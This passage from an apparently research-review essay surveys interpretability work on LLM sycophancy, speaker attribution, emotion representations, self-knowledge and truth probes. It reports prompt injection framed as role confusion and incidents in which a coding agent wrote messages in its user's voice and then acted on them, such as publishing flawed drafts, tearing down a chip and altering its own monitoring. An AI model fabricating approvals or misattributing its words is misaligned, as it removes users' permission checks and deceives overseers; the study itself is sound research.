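Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested many more wordings. They asked 14 open-weight models 42,608 factual questions with short answers. Each model answered every question without an opinion, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. The opinions came in 21 wordings, which the researchers grouped into eight dimensions:

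| Dimension | Examples | Effect of the choice of wording on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unity | "we think" or "I think" | the largest effect when the opinion was wrong |
| External source | a friend, an expert, an article or ChatGPT said so | among the three largest |
| Confidence | "very sure" or "not very sure" | among the three largest |
| Stake | for an important project, or just curious | at most 4 percentage points |
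| Consequence | already submitted an answer, or still exploring | at most 4 points |
| Expertise | an expert in the area, or not | at most 2 points |
| Hierarchy | "I will be evaluating your response", or "I always trust AI expertise" | at most 2 points |
| Social pressure | "Do not let me down", or no need to be accurate | at most 2 points |

When the opinion was wrong, "we think" lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. The next strongest wording, "An expert in this area said", lowered it by 16 points. "Not very sure" was the least persuasive wording, and ChatGPT was the least persuasive outside source.

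The result for "we think" is probably not all sycophancy. The full prompt was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" The literal answer to that question is X, so a model that gives X could be correctly reporting a belief, much as it should in KaBLE. Another version began with "We think" but then asked what "you" think. Only the full "we" version did worse than the expert, so this other version must have lowered accuracy by no more than 16 points. Much of the effect therefore depends on the wording of the question, not on the claim being shared. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have changed the task.

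Their main measure of sycophancy looks only at questions that a model gets right on its own:

sycophancy rate = right answers that become wrong / all answers that were right without the opinion

On questions they could answer correctly on their own, models followed the user about 20% of the time, averaged over models and topics. When a model was wrong on its own and the user suggested the right answer, the model adopted it about 53% of the time. Following users more on questions a model cannot answer itself is often sensible. Larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions, but no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user suggested another wrong answer.

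Both studies found that users gain little by claiming expertise, but their results differ on third-person experts. Wang's team found that a professor's opinion had less influence when it was attributed to "they", while in Seo's experiment an outside expert was more persuasive than a user who claimed expertise. The studies used different models and question formats, and "said" may sound firmer than "believe", so the results don't establish that models always give less weight to a third person's opinion.

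### Where the user's answer enters the computation

Wang's team looked for the layer at which the user's answer displaces the one the model has learned. They used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This gives a rough indication of which answer the model would choose if it stopped there. For each option *x*, they scaled the resulting score, l_x, between the lowest and highest of the four:

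decision score(x) = (l_x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

In the first ten of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead. When the user gave no opinion, the right answer pulled ahead between layers 16 and 19. When the user did give one, the user's answer pulled ahead instead, and the right answer never gained a strong lead. "Override" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because the opinion seems to keep the model from settling on the right answer in the first place.

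The researchers also copied activations between runs with and without the user's opinion. Inserting layer 32 activations from a run without the opinion reduced Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap induced agreement. But layer 32 is the last layer, and the answer is largely determined by then, so this swap comes close to copying the answer itself and provides little evidence of where the opinion took effect.

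Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, located the effect more precisely. They started with questions that a model answered correctly when no opinion was given but wrongly after the user stated one. For example, the right answer is D, helium, and the user says B, hydrogen. They also made a version that had no opinion but swapped the letters of these two options, so that B was the right answer. The model's answer changes from D to B in both altered versions, but only one involves an opinion.

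They then copied the vector at the last token from the original run into each altered run, one layer at a time, and measured how far this restored the answer D. When the letters were swapped, copying had almost no effect before layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the model retrieves its answer. When the prompt included an opinion, the effect began around layer 12. The user's answer therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves its own, and biases what it retrieves.

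A small number of attention heads in the earlier layers carry the user's opinion. Probes could recover the user's answer, but not the correct answer, from these heads' outputs. Switching off a few of them removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

The heads respond to more than a repeated letter or word. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it. The overlap was also eight of ten for questions without options, and when the user gave an opinion only after the model had answered.

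The question "Are you sure?" gives the model no alternative answer to adopt, and only four of the ten most influential heads were the same as when the user suggests one. Several of the heads specific to this kind of doubt carried the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it. This sycophancy cannot come from mistaking the user's claim for a fact, because the user has made no claim about the answer.

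### The model's picture of the user

A chatbot's activations contain information about who it is talking to. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dashboard from 2024 that used linear probes to read a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The dashboard displayed these assumptions during the conversation and let the user change them. This helped participants notice biased behaviour and gave them a greater sense of control.

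If sycophancy depends on what the model assumes about the user, changing those assumptions should change how often it agrees. The evidence so far is mostly against this. Claiming expertise is an easy way to change the assumptions, but it had little effect on agreement in either Wang's or Seo's experiments.

Wang's team found that the activations for beginners, intermediates and experts largely overlapped, and concluded that models do not represent the user's expertise. But they compared the activations only along a few main directions, which could miss smaller differences. The dashboard's probes could detect a user's education, which suggests that the model may instead represent expertise without this affecting whether the model agrees with the user.

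The user's apparent motives might matter more than their credentials, but assuming that a user wants validation is evidently not enough to make a model provide it. *Social Priors* (2026) cites work from the same year that attributes sycophancy to assumptions about the user, most often that the user wants validation. *Social Priors* examined this by comparing versions of a model that had learned different assumptions about people who use AI. Before replying, each version scored how likely the user was to want validation, to want objectivity, to be right, and to know more than the model. The version with an antisocial view of users was more likely to assume that they wanted validation, but it was no more sycophantic than the others. These scores are the model's stated assumptions, which may differ from those its activations encode.

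Steering can directly change how much a model agrees with the user. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared steering directions for sycophancy about facts and about opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, each direction worked about equally well on both kinds of sycophancy, but in Llama-3.1-8B the directions transferred much less well. There, the factual direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points and the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, but swapping the directions reduced the effects to between 11 and 19 points.

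Such directions are for agreement itself, so they don't show whether the model's representation of the user contributes to that agreement. A better test would steer a model along the dashboard's direction for the user's education and measure whether the model adopts the user's wrong answers more or less often.

### Misattribution, deference and persuasion

A model may repeat a user's mistake for at least three reasons. It may lose track of who made the claim and treat it as established (misattribution). Or it may attribute the claim correctly but either go along with it to please the user (deference) or give it too much weight as evidence (persuasion).

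*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that models agree with users because they are persuaded. The experiments gave two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option. The models followed such claims from every source. A user had more influence than a neutral third party, but much less than an expert, a reference work or several sources that agreed. When the prompt included how often a source had been right before, the models followed that source more as the figure rose.

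These results count against misattribution, because a model can't weigh claims by who made them if it has lost track of who that was. Stronger evidence comes from a version in which the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers. Models that changed their answer sided more often with the source than with the user. Shapira and colleagues repeated each question with the two answers swapped, so the models could not have been choosing the more plausible answer every time. They must have linked each answer to whoever gave it, unless they could pick out the source's answer from the order of the claims alone.

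To test for deference, the experimenters told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. A model that agrees to please the user should agree less when the user cannot see the answer, but hiding the answer made little difference.

This makes deliberate pleasing less likely, but it does not rule out deference. In both conditions, the prompt said that only factual correctness would count, which may have removed the incentive to please. Training that rewards agreement could also give a model a habit of agreeing regardless of who is watching.

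Shapira's team then asked whether agreeing with users and learning from other sources rely on the same parts of a model. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they estimated how much removing each weight, or parameter, *w* would discourage sycophantic answers:

score = average of (−w · ∂ℓ/∂w)

Here ℓ is the model's loss, which is higher when the sycophantic answer is less likely. From the model's billions of weights, the researchers excluded those that mattered most for ordinary answers and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero. Sycophancy fell, and performance on unrelated tasks stayed close to normal. But the models also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, including when these would have corrected a mistake.

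When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the original selection. When they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy, the overlap was 70–85%. The two behaviours therefore share some of their mechanism, but much of it may be separate.

The evidence favours the view that models correctly attribute a claim to the user but then give it too much weight, at least when the user names an answer. The most direct test would be to wait until a model has adopted the user's wrong answer, then ask it what the user believes and what it would have answered without the user's remark. None of these experiments did this. Another test would be to check whether the opinion heads also carry an answer from a textbook or from Mary, which is unclear because Chen's team studied only users'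 opinions. If they do, they carry suggested answers in general and not specifically the user's beliefs.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to rewrite the user's opinion in the third person before the model sees it. Wang's 13.6% difference supports this, as does the finding that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models follow a neutral third party less than they follow the user. The opinion should be attributed to someone without special credentials, since outside experts persuade models more than users do. Simulated surveys add indirect support, because they contained no user's opinion to agree with. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, found that asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think, made two models' answers less slanted toward socially approved ones.

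Rewriting the question removes the information that the belief is the user's. An assistant that reads "someone believes we use 10% of our brains" may state the fact correctly but never tell the user that they are mistaken. A system could avoid this by using the rewritten question only to find the fact and the original message to write the reply. Users can also leave out their opinion or say that they are unsure of it.

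Shapira's team found that instructing or steering models to resist users also made them less likely to accept a reliable source's answer. The drops in agreement with users and with reliable sources were closely correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for two open-weight ones). Models differ in the same way without any intervention. On a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 would do better on a test that measured only agreement with users, but the test would not show that it also resists good corrections.

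In Priya's chat, the only evidence that the meeting has moved to 5 is a user's claim, so a model trained to distrust users might keep the time at 3. Switching off the opinion heads could have the same drawback. Chen's team measured accuracy when users gave wrong opinions or none, but not when they gave correct ones, so the results don't rule this out.

Telling a model not to check facts helps it acknowledge users' false beliefs, but Nguyen and Salim warn that it could also suppress corrections that users need. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify…*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School comments on KaBLE and recommends registering the speaker's belief first and then checking the fact. A developer could require replies to have one field for what the user believes and another for what is true, much as a separate field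 for an agent's role reduced echoing. This would be useful only if the belief field didn't influence the answer in the truth field.

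## How a model tells its own words from other speakers' words

A model reads a user's opinions and its own earlier replies as one sequence of tokens. Unlike a person, it has no separate memory of having produced those replies. Its activations depend only on the tokens, so they would be the same if somebody else had typed the assistant's part of the conversation. The model can therefore recognise its own words only from the text, including the role tags.

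### Whose emotion, on whose turn

Some of the best evidence on how a model keeps speakers apart comes from a study of emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the residual stream over each story, and calculated a direction for each emotion:

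emotion vector = average for stories about that emotion − average for all emotions

The experimenters also removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors respond to more than emotion words. For example, a message about the death of a dog activated the "sad" vector even though it didn't mention sadness. Steering with the vectors changed the model's choices, which suggests that the model uses them. When they added the "blissful" vector to the description of an activity, the model was more likely to prefer that activity.

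To see whose emotion the vectors track, the researchers wrote eight user messages that called for a reply in a different mood. In one, the user says that AI systems make them nervous. The researchers measured the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of measurements were barely correlated (0.11). Measurements in the reply itself correlated more strongly with those at the colon (0.87) than with those from the user's message (0.59). The activations thus change from the user's mood to the mood of the reply before the model starts writing it.

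But a model that is comforting a frightened user still needs to know that the user is frightened. To find out where that information is, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, and chose the emotion of each at random. An excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. For every emotion they could then calculate four vectors, depending on whose emotion it was and whose turn the tokens came from:

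| | Human's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| On the human's turns | present speaker | other speaker |
| On the assistant's turns | other speaker | present speaker |

The model seems to represent emotions as the present speaker's or the other speaker's, rather than as the human's or the assistant's. The vector for an excited human on the human's turns closely resembled the vector for an excited assistant on the assistant's turns, and the two other-speaker vectors also resembled each other. Present-speaker and other-speaker vectors were nearly at right angles, so the activations at one token can carry both speakers' emotions with little interference. Both sets had much the same internal arrangement, with similar emotions close together, so the model seems to have two copies of the same map of emotions, in different directions.

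Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced almost the same vectors, and there was no significant sign of a representation reserved for either the human or the assistant. The representations depend on whose turn it is, just as the referents of "I" and "you" depend on who is speaking. If Priya writes an annoyed message, her annoyance lies along a present-speaker direction during her turn and an other-speaker direction while the assistant is replying. The Othello model's "mine" and "yours" worked in much the same way.

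The label "present speaker's emotion" slightly oversimplifies what these vectors contain. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a life-threatening dose. The test used the "terrified" vector from the original stories, and the vectors from those stories are closer to the present-speaker set. Its activation rose during the user's cheerful message. The user was not afraid, so the vector must have reflected the danger of the situation. The other-speaker vectors also partly represent how the present speaker might react to the other person's emotion.

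The dialogues also had only two speakers. When the assistant writes in Priya's group chat, she and Tom are both other speakers, so an other-speaker direction alone could not show which of them is annoyed.

### Looking up an emotion when it matters

A model could tell Priya's mood from Tom's by retrieving a person's mood when the text mentions that person. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with 16 texts in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence refers to both. When a word such as "her" referred back to a calm friend, the "calm" vector was weak in the early layers and grew stronger in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed weak. The model had evidently linked each emotion to a person and retrieved the right one, much as it retrieves the drink that goes with Bob.

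The team also looked for a direction that would show a character's emotion at every token, even while the character is talking about something else. They generated dialogues that began with a description of how a character feels, then trained a classifier to choose among 15 emotions from the activations on that character's turns. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the character does | Accuracy |
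|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

In the generated dialogues, the classifier could often identify an emotion that the character never showed. It did badly on a large collection of ordinary documents, where its readings were very low and the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned accidental patterns in its training data.

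They leave open whether the model has a lasting representation of a character's emotion. It might have one that a linear probe cannot read. It might also store the emotion in the keys and values at earlier tokens, where attention heads can retrieve it when it becomes relevant. The result with the calm friend makes the second possibility more plausible. In that case, a monitor that measured one direction at the current token would miss an emotion that the model could still retrieve a sentence later.

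### Would beliefs work the same way?

There are reasons to expect models to handle beliefs differently from emotions. A speaker's mood can affect everything they say, so a model predicting Tom's next words needs information about his mood almost constantly, but it needs his belief about the meeting only when the meeting comes up. Beliefs can also be true or false, so the model has to distinguish what the present speaker believes from what the other speaker believes and from the facts.

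The emotion experiment could be adapted to test this. An experimenter would write chats in which Priya and the assistant disagree about the time of the meeting, vary the two beliefs and the true time independently, and train a probe to read Priya's belief on her own turns. The experimenter would then use the same probe on the assistant's turns. If it read the assistant's belief there, the model would be representing beliefs relative to whoever is speaking, as it does with emotions. If it still read Priya's, the model would be representing the belief as hers regardless of who is speaking.

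The probes for Noor's belief about the milk cannot distinguish these possibilities, because one narrator tells the whole story. The difference matters for sycophancy. If the model represents the user's belief and the assistant's along separate directions, developers might be able to weaken the influence of the user's belief on the answer without removing the model's knowledge of what the user thinks.

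### Role tags and wording

A direction for the present speaker is little use to a model that can't tell who is speaking. Role tags identify the speaker, but the wording also gives clues, because users tend to ask questions and assistants tend to explain things. In ordinary conversations the tags and the wording agree, so a probe trained on those conversations could succeed by detecting either one.

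Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found a way to separate them. They took passages of ordinary web text and placed each one inside the tags for five different roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The words were identical under every tag, so a linear probe could learn only what the tags did to the activations. For each token *t* with activations *h*, the probe estimates the probability of every role, for example:

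reasoning score of *t* = P(reasoning | *h* at *t*)

They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The conversation contained the model's reasoning as well as its replies and the user's questions. The wording stayed the same while the tags changed:

| Tags around the conversation | Average reasoning score of the model's reasoning |
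|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's words had a reasoning score of 3% and the assistant's replies 5%, so the probe separated the roles well in a kind of text it hadn't been trained on. Removing the tags barely changed the scores, which suggests the probe was detecting more than the tags. When user tags surrounded the whole conversation, the probe still gave the reasoning passages only a 2% probability of belonging to the user role. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, where text that sounded like a user's still registered mainly as a user's when the tags marked it as tool output.

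The wording must therefore affect the activations much as a tag does, and it outweighs the tag when the two conflict. This is a security risk because a model may give text from an untrusted source the authority of whichever speaker the text resembles.

The measurements by Ye and colleagues do not quite establish their conclusion that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representations. Their probe could learn only from the tags, so the tags must leave some trace in the activations. When the wording points to a different role than the tag, the wording dominates the directions that this probe reads, but the model might still carry information about the tag elsewhere. A probe trained on conversations in which wording and tags vary independently would be better at finding that information.

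Studies of models' behaviour are consistent with weak separation between roles but cannot explain it. Ye and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which moving instructions from one role to another often left the model's output unchanged. This might happen because the model does not detect the role, or because it detects the role but does not use it. A third study they cite found that if each role always comes with the same kind of task during fine-tuning, a model can learn to recognise the task and ignore the role.

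Wording is sometimes an adequate guide to who is speaking. In the raw dialogues between Person 1 and Person 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could follow whose turn it was from the names in the text, without role tags. Models can have trouble when a speaker says something that sounds like somebody else, as the speech models did when Lee and colleagues tested them with swapped voices.

### Messages that the user never sent

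A model can also write something that sounds like its user. In 2026, several people reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written a message in their voice and then followed it as an instruction. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a person's computer, sometimes for long periods without a new message from that person.

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes asking the tool to find the five worst errors in a draft article. It listed five real typos and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the errors in it. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

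In April, a follow-up by Dwyer, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), collected cases from other people. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, describes more of them, and a commenter there added another. Four of the incidents show how the details vary:

| Task | Message in the user's voice | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an article for errors | the typos are intentional, so publish it | the agent published the draft and credited the message to the user |
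| Searching for cheap flights | that is enough, and I will check the other routes myself | the agent left the search unfinished |
| Managing rented computers | "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an AI chip) | the agent said that the user had given the instruction |
| Running an experiment | yes, save the changes and update the project's instructions | the user objected, and the agent agreed that the message was not theirs |

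The LessWrong post mostly concerns agents that were monitoring the training of other models unattended. Between checks, Claude Code sometimes wrote a message labeled "Human" that asked for a change in how it monitored the run, and then made that change. The post reports this behavior with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as the underlying model.

These reports do not show how common the fault is, because people notice it mainly when the agent does something they did not want. Dwyer saw it several times in one day and then not again for months. The reports do show that the fault can have consequences, because a coding agent often asks for permission before an important step, and an agent that writes its own "yes" removes that safeguard.

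### Software or model

Dwyer initially blamed the software around the model, Claude Code, for labelling text that the model had written for itself as the user's. If so, the model would not be making a mistake when it says "that was your message", because the message would appear in its input under the user's role tag. An update to Dwyer's follow-up reports doubts about this explanation, because readers had seen similar behaviour in other programs and with other companies' models, including on ChatGPT's website. The behaviour seemed to happen more often as a conversation approached the maximum length that the model can process.

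The model probably contributes to this confusion. Training on ordinary text teaches it to predict what anyone might write next, including a user. Chat software normally stops the model when it produces the special token that ends its turn, but the word "Human" in plain text does not necessarily stop it. The model can then continue with a plausible user message inside its own turn. If it relies more on wording than on tags to identify the speaker, as in the gardening conversation, it may afterwards process this message as the user's even though the tags are correct.

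A different glitch from the summer of 2026 also occurred without Claude Code, which supports this explanation. In *What Claude Saw Below*, Luke Nicholls (2026) describes sending Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 a message that broke off as if more text would follow. The models often responded with text in Nicholls's voice. Whenever Nicholls asked a follow-up question, the model attributed that text to Nicholls. The text was full of expressions Claude often uses, so the wording alone should have pointed to Claude. The model may have relied more on the content, which was in the first person and about Nicholls's life, or on Nicholls's message being unfinished.

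The clearest account of a software fault comes from another company, Cursor, which makes a code editor. In May 2026, a user reported in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 had offered several options and then acted on a reply choosing option B, though the user had sent no such reply. Cursor confirmed two faults. Its program sometimes inserted a message telling the model to continue after an interruption when there had been none. The model also repeated the labels that mark a user's message, and the program did not neutralise them, so the result could look like a real message from the user.

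Anthropic has since changed Claude Code in a way that also points to an interaction between the two. Notifications about background tasks now include an explicit statement that no human has provided any input. Anthropic said this was to prevent the agent from acting on approvals fabricated in the transcript. The change fits the experiment in the table, in which the agent asked whether to save its changes, received a notice that a background task had finished, and then wrote "Yes, please commit." The notice came where a reply would normally be. Anthropic had not commented publicly on the glitch with unfinished messages when Nicholls wrote about it.

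The change makes it unlikely that mislabelled text was the whole problem, because a correctly worded notice would not help if the software were filing the model's messages under the wrong role. But different incidents may have different causes. To identify the cause of a particular incident, an investigator would need the exact tokens the model received, including the role tags, and not just a screenshot of the chat. The investigator could then see whether the software had put the disputed message under the user's tag or the model had misattributed a message that was under the assistant's tag. In the second case, the investigator could reword the message to sound like an assistant and check whether the model still credited it to the user.

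The agent that accepted its user's correction may have checked the transcript again or just agreed with the user. Both would look the same, so the case doesn't establish that a model can find the true source of a message when someone asks. A fairer test would ask neutrally who wrote the message, and would include messages that the user did send.

One commenter on the LessWrong post raised the more worrying possibility that a model might invent a user's permission to skip a test to avoid having to choose between obeying the user and taking the shortcut. None of the reported cases shows that models do this strategically, and several of the invented messages, such as the one that ended the flight search, had no obvious benefit for the agent. Mistaking someone else's words for its own can also distort a model's decisions, because models judge actions more leniently when the conversation presents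 them as their own.

### Knowing what one has missed

Suppose the assistant loses its connection to Priya's chat for an hour. The meeting was set for 5 when the connection dropped, but Priya may have moved it again since. Before booking a room, the assistant should recognise that its information could be out of date and ask her. To do this, it has to attribute ignorance to itself, as it earlier had to attribute a false belief to Tom.

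*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) compared these two abilities in a text-based game. The model plays a character called "you", who is in a room with a teammate and one or more opponents. People put objects into containers, move them, leave and come back. At the end, one character has to name what is in a particular container, and a right answer earns that character's team a point. Before that, the model can tell someone what is in the container, ask someone, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, and passing loses nothing. The model should therefore tell or ask only when this would help its own team.

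| What the task tests | When the model should ask or tell | When it should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | it has left the room while others are still there, so it should ask its teammate | it saw the final contents |
| Its teammate's knowledge | the contents changed while the teammate was out | the teammate saw the final contents |
| True and false beliefs | the teammate has a false belief about the contents | the teammate's belief is true, even if they were out for part of the time |
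| Teammates and opponents | the exchange of information would be with the teammate | it would be with an opponent |

In the last task, lying to an opponent who has to answer also counts as correct. A player who always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would be right half the time in every task. Ackerman gave 26 scenarios ten times to each of 28 models released since May 2024, and once to each of ten people. The people did about equally well on all four tasks. Their scores show that people can play the game, but they can't be generalized to the public because all ten came from online groups interested in AI safety.

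When models had to act without writing any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The most recent models matched or exceeded the human participants on the tasks about others. No model did notably better than chance on the task about its own knowledge, and newer models did no better on it than older ones. Models that did well on one of the other tasks generally did well on the rest, but self-knowledge scores were unrelated to scores on any other task.

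Reasoning before acting largely removed the deficit. Several recent models then matched the people at judging their own knowledge, and the best models were almost perfect on all four tasks. When reasoning, models often copied out parts of the scenario and worked through them step by step in writing, instead of computing everything at once.

Ackerman also checked whether the models that succeeded without reasoning were following what other characters knew. Adding irrelevant events to a scenario had small and inconsistent effects, but adding more changes in what characters knew or believed made the models less accurate. These results are consistent with the models updating a representation of each character's knowledge, and a reaction to story length alone would not easily explain them.

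The gap between self and others is striking, but the tasks also differ in what the model has read. When the teammate has outdated information, the model has read exactly how the contents changed. When the model's own information may be outdated, its character was outside, so it has read nothing about a change and has to consider that one might have happened unseen. A player who thought a change unlikely could even sensibly pass to save half a point. Still, the people and the best models with reasoning understood when they were supposed to ask, so the intended answer cannot have been too obscure.

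Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the assistant can know that Tom's belief is false but cannot itself hold a belief it knows to be false. At best, it can recognise that its own belief might be wrong. A closer comparison would ask the model about another character who left at the same moment and missed the same events. If models could tell that this character needed to ask but not that "you" did, the problem would be in modelling oneself. If they failed for both, the problem would be in reasoning about events that nobody has described.

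Ackerman's results are compatible with the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the same emotion directions for itself and for others. In Ackerman's game, the self is a character in a story that the model receives as one description, whereas the emotion experiment concerned speakers taking turns. A model could also represent all speakers' emotions in the same way and still fail to work out what each speaker has missed. An assistant that has been disconnected should reason about what could have changed before it acts, because even recent models that judged other people's knowledge well did not reliably judge their own when they had to act immediately.

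## Lies, played roles and the model's own beliefs

An assistant that tells Tom the wrong time for the meeting may have missed Priya's last message, or it may have the right time and be lying. The words would be the same either way. Suppose Priya has moved the meeting to 5 and then says "It's at 3" to Tom. Whether she is lying depends on what she believes, what she says and what she wants him to believe:

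| Case | What Priya believes | What she says | What she wants Tom to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 5 | "It's at 3" | 3 |
| Error | 3, because she has forgotten the change | "It's at 3" | 3 |
| Slip of the tongue | 5 | "It's at 3" | 5 |
| Quotation | 5 | "My first message said it's at 3" | that her first message said 3 |
| Acting | 5 | "It's at 3", as a character in a sketch | nothing about the real meeting |

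Intentions are hard to establish in a language model, so researchers often leave intent out of their definition of a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) adopt a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, and note that everyday usage typically also requires an intent to deceive. Without that requirement, the definition separates lying from acting only by who counts as the speaker.

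A lie detector's output is hard to interpret unless we know whose belief it compares the statement with. Suppose a user asks an assistant to play a flat-earther, and it says that the Earth is flat. This matches the belief of the character it is playing but contradicts what the assistant would say by default. A detector that uses the character's belief will pass the statement, and one that uses the assistant's belief will flag it. If the character says that the Earth is round, the two results swap.

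von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, choose the assistant's belief. By their definition a model lies whenever it contradicts what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, even if it is playing a role that someone asked for. Their reason is practical, since a false claim can mislead a reader whatever produced it. That is sensible for a filter that looks for false content, but it would make every actor a liar, so a flag from such a detector isn't evidence of bad intent.

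### How a truth probe is built

Most detectors that look inside a model start from a truth probe, a linear probe that separates statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false. An experimenter trains it on simple statements whose truth is known, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa". Training finds a direction *w* and a constant *b* that best predict the labels from the residual stream *h*, usually at a statement's last token:

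P(true) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.

A simpler method sets *w* to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. To detect lies, an experimenter applies the probe to the model's statements and flags those that score low.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones.

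Almost everyone agrees on such simple statements, so we can't tell from the data whose belief the probe tracks. The same is true in the chat before Priya moves the meeting.

### Alice's opinion and Bob's mistakes

Researchers ran into this problem early, while trying to do without labels. Labels record what people know, and a model might know things that people do not. Contrast-consistent search, a method that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, therefore looks for a probe whose answers are merely consistent. It shows the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and minimises

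[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. The hope was that few things in a model besides knowledge would meet both conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that this hope was unfounded. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the text contains the word "banana", a probe can make both terms zero by giving p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The formula therefore gives this probe the same score as one that reads knowledge.

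They then showed that the problem occurs in practice. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and used the unsupervised methods to find out whether each review was positive. This worked until they added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly on the review itself. The prompt had emphasized her opinion by saying that she was an expert and that everyone copied her answers.

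Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that the probes may not have detected Alice's belief, only whether the word in her stated opinion ("positive" or "negative") matched the one in the proposed answer. Word matching is a harder way to explain another of their experiments, in which Alice had to name the topic of a text. Earlier examples showed her always answering wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. She had not yet given an opinion on the final text, so there was no word to match. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting values, still predicted her wrong answer for companies, although other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right one.

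Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether such probes still track the truth when the model itself gives false answers. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

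They trained probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. The score compares a probe with two others, one that reads the right answer in Alice's texts (the ceiling) and one that reads Bob's answer in Bob's texts (the floor):

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method recovered 89% of the gap, and 75% when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. The probes generalised best in the middle layers and became less predictable in later ones. So the probes could usually still read the right answer inside the model even when its output was Bob's wrong one.

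This is good evidence that a model can hold a right answer that it doesn't give, but weaker evidence about whether the probe reads the truth or what Alice would say. Alice is always right, so either signal would produce the same scores. A third character who was right about some subjects and wrong about others could have distinguished these possibilities.

### Conversations that reverse a truth probe

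The quirky models learned their two sets of answers in training. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation alone can reverse a truth probe's readings.

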